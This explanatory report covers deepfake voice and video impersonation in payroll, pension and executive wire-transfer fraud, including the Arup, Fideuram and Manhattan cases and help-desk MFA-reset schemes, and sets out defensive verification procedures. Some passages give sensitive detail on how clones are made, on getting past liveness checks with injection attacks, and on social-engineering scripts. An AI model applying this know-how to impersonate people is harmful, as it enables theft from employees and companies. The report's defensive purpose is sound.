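# AI voice and video impersonation in payroll and benefits fraud

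## How wages and benefits are paid, and where an impostor can step in

In payroll and benefits fraud by impersonation, a criminal poses as someone entitled to money or able to send it, and gets the staff who handle wages, company payments or retirement accounts to pay the wrong person. The criminal may pose as a chief executive, an employee or a retired account holder. Emails, phone calls and stolen personal details are often enough, but some criminals now also use synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered. Synthetic media that imitates a real person is called a deepfake. Where the deception causes a loss depends on how the money normally moves. In the United States, wages and retirement savings take different routes until the last step.

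### One paycheck

A new employee gives her employer the name of her bank, the type of account, the account number and the routing number, which identifies the bank. The payroll company ADP, in *ACH payroll*, also lists how much of each paycheck should go to that account. Someone enters all this in the HR system, the employer's database of staff records, where it stays until someone changes it. Some employers pass the details on to an outside payroll company, which runs the payments.

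The money moves through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) Network, which carries payments between American bank accounts in batches. Nacha, the organisation that governs the network, counted 8.7 billion direct deposits in *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026), including pensions and tax refunds as well as wages. Nacha estimates in its *ACH Payments Fact Sheet* that about 93% of American workers receive their pay by direct deposit.

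Nacha's *How ACH Payments Work* describes the route a wage payment takes. Before each payday, the employer sends its bank each employee's account details, the amount due and the pay date. The bank combines these payments with other employers' and sends them to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House. The operator sorts the payments and sends each one to the employee's bank, which credits her account. Most of these payments settle within one banking day. Nacha's *ACH File Overview* describes the payment file as plain text in lines of exactly 94 characters. A line near the top gives the company, the purpose and the date, and below it each employee has a line with her name, account number and amount.

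Nacha's *ACH Network Rules Pandemic-Related FAQs* (2021) quotes a rule that the receiving bank "may rely solely on the account number" when it posts a payment, even if the names don't match. In February 2026, a credit union wrote to its trade association about an employer who had misread a 4 as a 9 and sent a member's paycheck to a stranger, who spent it. Utah's Credit Unions replied in *ACH Name/Number Mis-Match* (2026) that the receiving institution could have rejected the payment over the name but had no duty to. A criminal who gets his own account number into the HR system can divert a paycheck the same way, even if every bank in the chain follows the rules.

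There are a few checks along the payment route, most of them optional. An employer can first send a test entry that moves no money, which Nacha recommends whenever an account number or bank changes. The test lets the receiving bank confirm that the account data are accurate, but it reveals little about who owns the account, since an account opened by a criminal is still real. To check the owner, the employer needs a separate lookup service, which Nacha's *How ACH Works* lists as another available method.

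Two newer rules aim at fraud directly. Since 20 March 2026, wage payments must carry the label "PAYROLL", so that a receiving bank can notice when several people's wages start going to one account. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the bank does not have to act on what it notices. Since June 2026, every bank and every business that sends payments through the network must also have a procedure for detecting fraudulent entries, but Nacha does not require anyone to apply it before the money arrives.

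### One retirement payout

More parties handle retirement money. In a 401(k), the best-known American workplace savings plan, each employee has an individual account, to which the employer often contributes. Private plans of this general type had about 126 million participants and more than $9 trillion in assets in 2023, according to *Retirement Plans* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The employer sponsors the plan. A recordkeeper runs the accounts, the website and usually the call centre, and a payroll provider forwards the contributions. To recover money that a thief had taken from her account in Colgate's plan, Paula Disberry sued the recordkeeper, the company's benefits committee and the bank that held the assets, Fox News reported.

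Voya (2023), a recordkeeper, describes the payout steps in a guide for employers. The account holder makes a request online or by phone. The employer gets an email about the request, and someone there approves it on a website. Voya then processes it, and the money goes out. In some plans, an outside administrator reviews the request before the employer sees it. Hardship withdrawals need signed paperwork, as do payouts to married people whose plan requires the spouse's consent. Voya offers payment by bank transfer only when the account holder's bank details have been on file for at least seven days, which gives the real owner about a week to notice a change.

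The employer's approval may not stop an impostor. Betterment's *Managing Distributions* asks employers to confirm whether the person still works there, whether the type of request fits, whether the documents are complete, and whether the vesting percentage (the share of the employer's contributions that the employee has earned the right to keep) is accurate. An impostor's request can pass all of these checks because he is asking for exactly what the real employee could ask for. Some employers skip these checks for former employees. In *What to do when employees leave your company*, Capital Group offers employers a preauthorisation option that lets former employees roll over or cash out their savings without the employer's approval. This suits an employer with many leavers, but it leaves the recordkeeper's identity check as the main safeguard against impostors.

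Pension payments often travel over the same ACH Network as wages, but they do not carry the "PAYROLL" label, which Nacha reserves for earnings from employment. A bank that uses this label to watch for redirected pay will not catch a stolen pension.

### Four places where a false identity moves money

The most direct approach does not involve payroll. The criminal poses as an executive and orders a finance employee to make a payment. Company staff then release the money from the company's account, and it can be gone the same day.

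Help desk staff reset passwords and login devices but don't send payments. A criminal who persuades them to reset an employee's login, however, may then be able to open her email, the HR system or her retirement account and make changes while posing as her. This is called account takeover, and it worries security teams partly because the criminal doesn't need to talk to anyone after the reset. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) warns that criminals use cloned voices to get employees to disclose information and grant access to internal systems.

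Payroll redirection is slower and involves smaller sums. The criminal poses as an employee, asks HR or payroll to change the employee's bank details, and waits for payday. The first sign of the fraud is usually that the employee's wages have not arrived.

Finally, a criminal can pose as the account holder and ask the recordkeeper for a payout. Many companies hold the personal information needed to do this. The GAO points out that employers share participants' data with recordkeepers, asset managers and others, that some of these firms sell it, and that each additional holder raises the chance of exposure, and therefore of identity theft.

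At each of these points, a person or a website accepts a claim about who is asking, and the rest is routine processing. The banks that later handle the payment see only an account number and an amount. Nacha therefore suggests that employers may be best placed to guard against unauthorised payments, for instance by controlling changes to payment instructions.

### How a voice clone and a face swap work

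A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Simon King, a speech researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes two ways to make one in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). Text-to-speech software takes written words, works out how a person would say them (so "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine"), predicts the acoustic features of that speech, and generates the sound. In voice conversion, one person talks and the software produces the same utterance in another person's voice.

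Either way, the software needs a sample of the target's voice. Developers used to train or adjust the system on recordings of the target, and *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that this training once took hours of speech and now takes minutes. With the most common method in current research, the user supplies a short recording at the moment of use, and the software imitates it without this training. Many of these systems are designed like programs that generate text. They treat the sample as the beginning of a recording and continue it with new words.

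How short can the sample be? Four studies from 2026 varied the length and got different answers:

| Study | Lengths tested | What happened to the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) | from about 1 second | poor below 2 seconds, no real gain after 4 |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) | 2 to 8 seconds | small gains, levelling off at 6 to 8 |
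| Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS* | 3 to 24 seconds | still rising at 24 |
| *Alania-2* (2026) | 5 to 120 seconds | best at 20 to 30, speech breaks down by 60 |

The results differ partly because the teams scored likeness with different software or different human raters, on different voices, so the scores are not directly comparable. The last two rows are also developers' tests of their own products. Still, the results are roughly consistent across all four: a few seconds of clear speech give a recognisable imitation, and up to about half a minute may improve it. Many executives have far more than that online, in interviews and recorded talks.

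Human listeners are a better test of a cloned voice than software scores. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips were of two different real people with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer 11% of the time.

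These listeners did not know the speakers. A 2025 study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, raises the possibility that a clone would be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. Familiarity may therefore protect an executive whose assistant of ten years answers the phone, but it does little for a help desk at a large company, where the person answering has probably never heard the caller before.

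For a voicemail, a criminal can type a script, generate it several times and send the best version, but the recording cannot answer questions. On a live call, he has to reply at the speed of conversation. Text-to-speech can start quickly enough (*Alania-2* reports about a tenth of a second before the first sound), but a person still has to type the reply. Voice conversion removes the typing because the criminal speaks the reply himself, but the converted speech may retain traces of his own voice. A system in *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) identified the original speaker from converted speech about 80% of the time when it had one genuine recording of each candidate, and about 96% of the time with twenty. To use this method, investigators would need a recording of the call and a genuine recording of the suspect's voice.

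A face swap is roughly the video equivalent of voice conversion. *BabelFake* (2026) describes it as replacing the face of a real person on camera while keeping their head position, expressions and eye movements. The paper distinguishes this from lip synchronisation, which alters only the mouth in a video to fit new speech, and from portrait animation, which creates a whole performance from a still picture. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough for a live face swap. The swap changes only the picture, so a criminal who plans to talk on a video call must also fake the voice. Vendors sell liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the sensor, and some attackers try to get round them with injection attacks, which feed false video straight into the software.

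### Who someone is, and what they may order

Security staff distinguish between identity proofing, authentication and authorisation, which a worried employee on the phone tends to treat as one thing. Identity proofing establishes who a person is, usually once, from documents, records and a face image. Authentication checks that a returning person is the one who enrolled. Authorisation determines what that person may do.

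Two roles for employers' staff in Voya's payout system show the difference between confirming who someone is and allowing them to release a payment. An Approver can release a payout. A Reviewer can search for and view any transaction but cannot release one. Suppose a benefits clerk has the Reviewer role. HR examined her passport when she joined, so her identity is proofed, and she logged in this morning with a security key, so the system has authenticated her. She still cannot release a payment. The same applies to a finance director at a company where two people must release any large transfer. If he calls and asks a clerk to send one at once and tell nobody, the clerk must refuse even if the voice is really his.

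Deepfakes target identity proofing and authentication. They don't weaken a rule about who has authority, provided that staff apply it even to people they recognise. Nacha's definition of "False Pretenses" makes a similar distinction, covering payments that someone obtains by lying about their identity, their authority to act for another person, or who owns the account that will receive the money. Account ownership needs its own check, even after staff have verified identity and authority.

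### Grading the evidence

Published accounts of deepfake theft vary a great deal in what stands behind them. Four grades cover most cases:

- confirmed by police or the victim
- alleged in a charge, which a court may not yet have tested
- reported by unnamed sources
- no synthetic media reported

The grade applies only to the claim that synthetic media was used. A theft can be certain even if the use of a cloned voice is a guess. Ordinary phone calls often leave no recording, and the employee who took the call is a poor judge of whether the voice was real. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners correctly recognised real voices as real only 67% of the time. A victim who says afterwards that the caller "must have been AI" could easily have been talking to a good mimic or a confident stranger, and AI is a more comfortable explanation to give an employer. Even when a case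 is graded "confirmed", it is worth checking how the police or the company knew that synthetic media was used.

Details become less accurate as accounts are repeated, even in careful publications. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, puts the loss in the theft from the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong at nearly 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million. The headline of the CNN story it cites gives $25 million, about eight times as much. The paper also describes a $35 million theft in the United Arab Emirates that used a cloned voice. It dates the theft to October 2021, the month the Forbes article it cites came out, so that may be when the theft was reported, not when it happened. Its only sources for the case are the Forbes article, whose headline credits the finding to police, and a technology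 company's web page. Neither is a police document, and the case should not be graded until one is found.

Industry warnings are often even vaguer. JPMorganChase's post on cloned voices begins by citing "recent reporting" of a rise in such attacks but names no victim. The rise may well be real, but nobody can assess a case that has no name or date.

The last grade, "no synthetic media reported", means only that no one has reported it, so the criminal may still have used synthetic media. The distinction hardly matters to a payroll clerk, since the wages went to the wrong account either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to spend money on software that detects fake voices or on a second person to approve changes of bank details.

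## Checking an urgent payment order from an executive

When an executive orders a large payment, the request often goes to one person in the finance department who is used to acting on such requests. Companies make these payments to buy other companies, settle lawsuits and lend to subsidiaries, and some of those deals are urgent and secret. The money usually goes by wire transfer, a single bank-to-bank payment that can leave within hours, while wage payments wait for batches and pay dates. A criminal posing as the executive may therefore need to deceive only one or two people for a few hours.

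Three large thefts show how this works, though the evidence that the thieves used synthetic media varies. Police confirmed its use in Hong Kong, unnamed sources reported it in Italy, and prosecutors in New York have alleged it.

### Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024

A finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee at first suspected phishing because the sender wanted a secret transaction, according to a CNN report on a police briefing in February 2024. The employee stopped doubting the request after a video call, because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues, and then made 15 transfers. By 29 January, when police received a report, the firm had lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million), according to Hong Kong Free Press. CNN wrote that the employee discovered the fraud by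 checking with head office.

Police did not name the company at the time. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that everyone on the Arup call except the employee was an impersonation, that the criminals had prepared the videos in advance, and that the videos involved no dialogue or interaction with the employee. This differs from the common retelling of a live meeting with face-swapped executives. It is less clear how far the faces were synthetic. Chan said the criminals found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to emulate their voices, which could mean entirely new footage or real footage with new speech laid over it. Arup's mention of fake images does not settle this either.

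Chan spoke within days of the report, when the investigation was still open and nobody had been arrested. Hong Kong Free Press does not give the basis for his account, but the employee was on the call and could have told the police about the lack of dialogue.

The supposed chief financial officer was a recording, so almost any question might have exposed the fraud. Understandably, the employee asked none. A junior employee in a meeting of senior people expects to listen, and a short briefing followed by written instructions would not seem strange. Asking questions has become a less reliable check since 2024, because a criminal using a live face swap can answer them.

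The loss was spread over payments averaging about HK$13 million each, so checking any one of them, even the tenth, would have saved a good part of the money.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the theft in September 2026, seven months after it happened. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives the same outline, citing two unnamed sources. Both banks declined to comment. This report therefore grades the use of a cloned voice as "reported by unnamed sources".

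The fullest sequence of events is in il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which retells Corriere's account:

1. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa. The sender wanted urgent transfers to save an overseas deal that mattered to the parent bank, and claimed that for technical reasons the money had to pass through Fideuram's treasury.
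2. Molesini then got a phone call, apparently from the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew the man and recognised his voice. The real lawyer had nothing to do with it.
3. Emails in the style of the law firm followed, with the names of the companies and the foreign accounts to pay.
4. Fideuram's finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instruction, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

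All the transfers went out within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Fideuram's internal checks soon found irregularities, and the bank alerted other banks and the authorities abroad, but the money had already left.

In these accounts the criminals never imitated Messina's voice. They impersonated him by text message to give the order, and used the voice clone for the lawyer who confirmed it. That was probably the better use of a clone, because Molesini had reason to trust a second person who seemed to know about the deal independently. The case also weakens the idea that knowing someone's voice protects against clones, since Molesini recognised the voice as that of a lawyer he knew.

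il Giornale sees the cloned voice as the step up from earlier frauds on Italian businesses, such as the €5.5 million taken from the gambling company Sisal and the €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont. But it also lists the case of Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter, who sent nearly €1 million to criminals posing as Italy's defence minister. Reuters reports that they too had used AI to mimic a voice, a year earlier. Prosecutors got almost all of that money back.

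The figures for Fideuram don't add up:

| Outlet | Sent | Recovered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | €95 million | roughly €53 million | some €36 million |
| il Giornale | about €95 million | more than €40 million returned from China, €13 million seized in Portugal | at least €36 million |
| Forbes Italia | about €95 million | "part of the sum" | €36 million, given as the final loss |

If €95 million left and €53 million came back, €42 million should be missing, which is €6 million more than the reported loss of €36 million. The Chinese bank that blocked "more than 40 million" may have returned as much as €46 million, which would account for the difference, or investigators may have traced another €6 million without recovering it. None of the three outlets explains the difference. It is also unclear whether the €13 million in Portugal has been "recovered", because il Giornale describes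 it as under seizure, and a court seizure does not by itself return money to the bank. The €36 million loss may not be final, because investigators are still pursuing the money, which the criminals had turned into cryptocurrency, through requests to several countries.

Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Reuters' sources said that neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. One source said Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe.

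### The Manhattan indictment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, over thefts totalling about $129 million. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" seems to be only the department's wording. Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* that the indictment uses the term "artificial intelligence".

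The grade is "alleged in a charge". Police in Spain and Britain arrested the men between June and September, and American requests for their extradition are pending. No court has tested the allegations, and Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. Accounts differ on small details, such as the dates of two of the three arrests, which the Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* puts about a month later than the prosecutors do.

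Prosecutors say the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026). They say the group targeted thousands of companies, often their accounting departments (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). Brinsa writes that the usual target was someone with enough authority to approve a large wire transfer.

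One approach in the indictment began on 8 October 2024 with an email to an employee of a New York investment bank. The sender posed as the chief executive and claimed to want the employee's help with a deal. The email came through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached. Companies use such services for real contracts, so the format itself would not look suspicious. The sender also named an outside lawyer for the employee to phone to arrange a "compliance call" that same day.

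Prosecutors say the group next got the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false chief executive then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major international firm, played by another member of the group. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms. An employee who looked up the name would find a genuine profile, but that would not confirm that the caller was that lawyer. The false lawyer then told the employee where to send the money.

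According to the prosecutors, Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In it, the lawyer justifies secrecy by saying that the company to be bought is publicly listed, so talk could lead to insider trading. If the employee asks who else knows, the lawyer says that the chief executive expected this question and that nobody else has signed a nondisclosure agreement yet. After that, as Brinsa observes, even a quiet word with a colleague feels like going around the boss. The employee may also believe that talking to a colleague breaks a legal promise.

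Heaton argues that the second voice, the lawyer's, was there to stop anyone checking. The employee got the lawyer's name only from the false chief executive, so the lawyer's word is not independent confirmation, even though it seems to be to the employee.

The group may not have needed a clone for every role. Few accounting employees know the voice of a partner at a foreign law firm, so a man with a plausible accent and a script could play one without AI. At Fideuram the target knew the lawyer, so the criminals apparently did need a clone. The charge that the group used AI covers the whole scheme. Brinsa describes the email and the lawyer in the New York approach, but does not say whether the employee ever heard or saw a fake chief executive.

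The total deserves some caution as well. Prosecutors list six victims with exact losses:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

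The amounts itemized in the announcement add up to about $31.9 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The announcement doesn't break down the other three quarters of the $129 million total. The total could still be correct, since prosecutors often list only some victims, but nobody outside the case can check it yet.

The alleged method closely resembles the one used in the Fideuram theft, with a supposed chief executive, then a supposed lawyer, then transfers to accounts in China, Portugal and other countries. The dates also overlap, but these similarities are not enough to attribute both cases to the same people, because the method is easy to copy.

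### Attempts that failed

The employee at the New York bank believed the story and authorised a wire of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office, which processes approved payments, stopped it at the last moment, Edelson (2026) writes in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Brinsa notes that prosecutors cover this in half a sentence and don't say why the back office stepped in. The reason could have been a new payee, missing paperwork or somebody's hunch.

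A month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same group. The sums were similar, and at both banks the group deceived the person it targeted. The visible difference is that in New York, someone who had not been part of the conversation held the payment. This suggests that such a review can help, but two cases are limited evidence. Nobody has published what happened at the Rhode Island bank after the employee was deceived, and a back office there may also have reviewed the wire and approved it.

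Bloomberg reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition. A caller then phoned the executive with a good imitation of Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

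The other company was the advertising group WPP. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that criminals had opened a WhatsApp account with a photo of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to set up a video meeting. During the meeting, they played a voice clone and YouTube footage of an executive while posing as Read in the chat window. Read described the attempt in an email to colleagues, and WPP confirmed that it had failed, so this case gets the grade "confirmed by the victim". WPP credited its staff's vigilance but did not say what had exposed the fraud.

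In these cases, neither questioning the caller nor having a back office check the order took special equipment. The cases can't show how often either check works, because companies have little reason to publicise an attempt that cost them nothing.

### Ending the contact and calling back

The steps in the procedure below are ending the contact, calling back, getting approval from a second person outside the conversation, checking the receiving account independently, and holding the payment for a set time. Each step after the first covers a gap left by the previous one.

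The employee hangs up or leaves the chat and keeps only the details of the request: who supposedly ordered the payment, the amount, the recipient, and the reason. The employee does not have to decide whether the voice was real, which people do badly. A fixed sentence such as "I have to call you back on all payment requests" helps because it accuses nobody.

Ending the call would have broken the sequence of contacts that all the thefts depended on, though it would not by itself have stopped any of them. In the alleged Manhattan scheme, the email led the employee to the false chief executive, who led the employee to the false lawyer. An employee who hangs up on the false chief executive may get a call from the false lawyer five minutes later. Staff should treat every message and call about the same payment as one conversation until they have reached somebody through a channel they chose themselves.

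This step fails when employees are afraid to hang up on the chief executive, who may well be annoyed if the call is real and urgent. The chief executive can address this by announcing the rule in writing beforehand and accepting it graciously the first time it delays a real deal. Brinsa similarly says that an employee who holds a wire transfer should be able to count on the company's support even if the caller really was the boss.

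The employee **calls the executive back** on a number already in the company's records. At Arup, the employee could have called the chief financial officer in Britain. The fraud collapsed when the employee checked with head office, but by then 15 transfers had been made. At Fideuram, a call from Molesini to Messina's known number would have exposed the fraud before the false lawyer could confirm the order. In the American cases, the employee could have called the chief executive's office or the law firm's main switchboard. The group allegedly used the names of real lawyers, so the switchboard would have connected the employee to a lawyer who had never heard of the deal.

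The most common mistake is to call a number supplied with the request. The email of October 2024 named a lawyer to call, and an employee who used the contact details in such a message could reach the criminals while believing they were checking the order. Replying in the same WhatsApp chat carries the same risk. Caller ID is also unreliable, since criminals can fake it. The number has to come from the staff directory or an old contract, and one phone call should not be enough to change an executive's directory entry. A criminal who has taken over the executive's phone number or work account may still be able to answer, which is one reason not to rely on callback alone.

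Sometimes the executive doesn't answer, for example because it is 10 a.m. in Hong Kong in January and 2 a.m. in London. The rule must then require the employee to hold the payment or call another named person who can speak for the executive. If the rule lets the employee go ahead after two unanswered calls, criminals only need to send the order when the executive is unlikely to answer.

Calling an executive back to check his identity won't expose the fraud if he has been deceived himself. In the Fideuram case, the finance director received the order from the real chairman, Molesini, who would have confirmed it in good faith on a callback. So the employee should also ask during the callback, "Who asked you for this, and have you spoken to them on a number you already had?" If the executive cites a WhatsApp message and a call from a lawyer, the employee has to call back the person who supposedly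 started the request.

### A second approver who was not on the call

Many companies require dual approval, meaning that two people must each release a payment. This only helps against impersonation if the second person decides independently.

At least two people handled the Fideuram payments, the chairman and the finance director. The finance director relied on the chairman's word, and probably on the supporting emails, but all of that information came from the criminals. It is unclear from published accounts whether a further approver had to sign. If one did, and the finance director briefed them, that approval would have rested on the same false story.

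The second approver should therefore start from the company's own records and check whether there is a board decision or a signed contract, whether the company has hired the law firm, and whether the legal department knows about it. In Fideuram's case, the approver could have called the treasury department at Intesa, the parent bank. If Intesa really needed €95 million moved for a deal, somebody there besides the chief executive should have known. These checks also work when the executive has been deceived, because they test whether the deal exists and don't depend on who is asking.

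The New York bank is the best example of this step, although its back office may have been following some other rule. At the Rhode Island bank and the hospital systems, a second approver checking the records would probably have found no deal. The published accounts do not cover whether those victims already had dual approval or, if they did, how it failed.

Criminals usually get around this check by demanding secrecy, which makes consulting a second approver look like a leak. Real acquisitions also require secrecy, and insider trading law is a legitimate concern, so a company can't tell staff that every secret request is false. It can, however, clear two or three people in advance for every confidential payment, perhaps the treasurer and the head of the legal department. An employee can then consult one of them without breaking confidence, and has a good reason to stop if the caller objects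 to anyone on that list.

Criminals can also get around dual approval by inviting both approvers to the same fake meeting. A call full of familiar faces, like the one at Arup, might persuade two people as easily as one, so the second approver should not join the call. They can also split the money into sums below the limit for a second signature. The accounts of the Arup theft don't mention whether the company had such a limit, but the 15 transfers suggest that checking each payment against a limit separately is risky. It is safer to apply the limit to the total sent to new payees at one person's request over, say, a week.

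A small office may have only one person in finance. An owner or outside accountant can then act as the second approver, unless the criminals are impersonating that person.

### Checking the account and holding the payment

Even when a deal is real, the bank details may be false. Brinsa advises that someone who wasn't on the call should confirm the account using information the callers didn't supply. For a supplier the company has paid before, this means comparing the account with past payments and calling a known contact about any change. A new payee has no payment history, so the approver has to find it in a public register, call it on a published number, and ask the paying company's bank what it can confirm about the account holder.

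At Fideuram, the account details came in the emails that imitated A&O Shearman. A call to the law firm's main number would probably have exposed both the emails and the earlier phone call as fake. In the alleged American scheme, the money went to accounts in nine countries, including Slovakia, Greece and the United Arab Emirates. An American hospital system about to pay for a confidential deal could reasonably ask why the seller banks in a country where it has no business.

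Checking the name on the receiving account is probably the weakest of the checks on its own. Criminals can open an account in the name of a real-looking company, or invent a deal that fits the country where they have an account, and the name will then match. Not all banks offer a way to compare the name with the account number before a payment. A mismatch is a strong reason to stop, but a match doesn't show that the order is genuine.

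With timed release, the bank or the company's payment system holds an approved payment for a set time before sending it. A company might hold the first payment to any new account until the next working day if the payment exceeds a certain sum. Voya similarly waits seven days before paying a retirement saver's new bank account.

Fideuram is the clearest case for holding payments. The bank's own checks found the problem quickly, but the transfers had left within a few hours. If the same checks had run during a one-day hold, the bank could have cancelled the payments without having to chase the money through China and Portugal. At Arup, a hold on the first transfer would have given the employee time to speak to head office, where the fraud was eventually exposed. The New York wire must also have waited between approval and dispatch, because the back office was able to stop it.

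A hold on a payment helps only if staff use the time to check the order. If the payment goes out automatically the next morning, the company has only delayed its loss, and criminals who can keep a story going for a week will not mind waiting a day. It is better to hold the payment until a named person records that the callback, the second approval and the account check are all complete.

Exceptions are the larger threat to timed release. Deals have closing dates, and sooner or later a senior person will have a good reason to demand immediate payment. If one executive can waive the hold by phone, a criminal imitating that executive can too. A waiver needs at least the same callback and second approval as the payment. Companies can also avoid much of the pressure by verifying the other side's bank details weeks earlier, while the lawyers are still drafting.

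### Code words and personal questions

Some companies and families agree on a code word that a caller must give to prove who they are. This costs nothing and does not depend on how good the fake is, because copying a voice does not reveal the word. The executives in the Arup fraud were recordings, so they could not have responded to a request for a code word.

People forget a code word they may need once in five years. They write it down, often in the email account that a criminal may already be reading. An employee who is unsure of the procedure may say the word first and ask the caller to confirm it. If anyone says it to a possible impostor, everybody has to learn a new one. A single word for a whole department is easier to manage, but more people can leak it.

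A company can agree on a code word with its chief executive, but hardly with every partner at every outside law firm, and criminals increasingly impersonate such outsiders. A code word also doesn't help when the executive has been deceived. Molesini could have given his finance director the right word, and the €95 million would still have been transferred.

A personal question like the one at Ferrari avoids some of this. Nobody has to remember or store a secret in advance, and the caller can't prepare for a question the employee has only just thought of. But the check is unreliable if the answer is in a public interview, or in emails or a calendar that a criminal may have accessed. The real executive may also have forgotten the answer, and some employees won't question their boss this way.

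Both methods are more useful for stopping a payment than for releasing one. A wrong answer, a refusal or a sudden hang-up is a good reason to report the call to security, but the employee should hang up and call back even after a right answer, because it doesn't prove the caller is genuine.

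## Restoring access for an employee who says they are locked out

Many employers let staff change their own bank details on a payroll website, and anyone logged in to an employee's account can make the change. A criminal who persuades the help desk to reset that employee's login can therefore redirect at least the next paycheck, even though a call about a broken phone does not look like a payment request.

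A criminal posing as a locked-out employee has to persuade only one help desk worker. Most companies protect logins with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, typically a code or prompt on the employee's phone. If the worker resets the password and registers the caller's phone as the employee's, the criminal passes every later check. The American Hospital Association (2024) warned that this defeats even phishing-resistant MFA, such as a security key that will not work on a fake site. The criminal doesn't need the key once the help desk has enrolled his own device.

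Some logins give a thief access to far more money than the employee's own pay. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes callers who posed as hospital finance staff. After the help desk reset their access, they changed the bank details that insurers and payment processors held for the hospital, diverting its income.

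### The calls Okta tracks as O-UNC-034

Since August 2025, Okta, which sells login systems to employers, has tracked a cluster of related attacks it calls O-UNC-034. According to *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025), the caller poses as an employee and asks the help desk for a password reset. The caller then enrols their own second proof of identity, such as an app or phone number, opens a payroll application like Workday or ADP, and changes the employee's bank details.

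Criminals often call the help desk twice. Brett Winterford, who heads threat intelligence at Okta, told IT Brew's *Payroll pirates now causing havoc in more industries* (2025) that the criminal typically gets the password first, then calls back, probably reaching a different worker, and says he has his password but needs his MFA reset. The caller's working password seems reassuring to the second worker. If the workers share a log, they can treat two resets for one person within a few days as a single request and check it more strictly.

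Okta found these attacks in education, manufacturing, retail and healthcare. Winterford said education and manufacturing were "massively targeted" but couldn't say why. Okta believes the group works from West Africa. Diallo lists logins from Nigerian internet addresses, but also logins through services that hide a user's location, so the addresses alone are weak evidence of where the group is.

In *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* (Prince, 2025), Winterford says that stealing individual employees' wages is profitable only at scale, and that a little research would let criminals pick out high earners or people about to receive an exit package. Another theory is that small thefts attract less attention from the police. Neither Prince nor Diallo gives a number of victims or a total loss, so the scale of these thefts remains Okta's impression.

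*Anatomy of an Attack*, by the Unit 42 investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an unnamed organisation whose employees began to complain of missing pay. Someone had phoned its payroll, IT and HR help desks, posed as staff, and obtained password resets and new MFA devices. The caller took over three accounts. The suspicious changes raised no alarm for weeks because the logins were valid.

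### The physician's paycheck

Binary Defense, another security company, investigated a theft at a healthcare provider in December 2025. Its account, *When Paychecks Become the Prize*, covers the technical side and identifies the victim only as an employee. Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay* summarises an interview with The Register in which an investigator described the phone call and gave the victim's profession.

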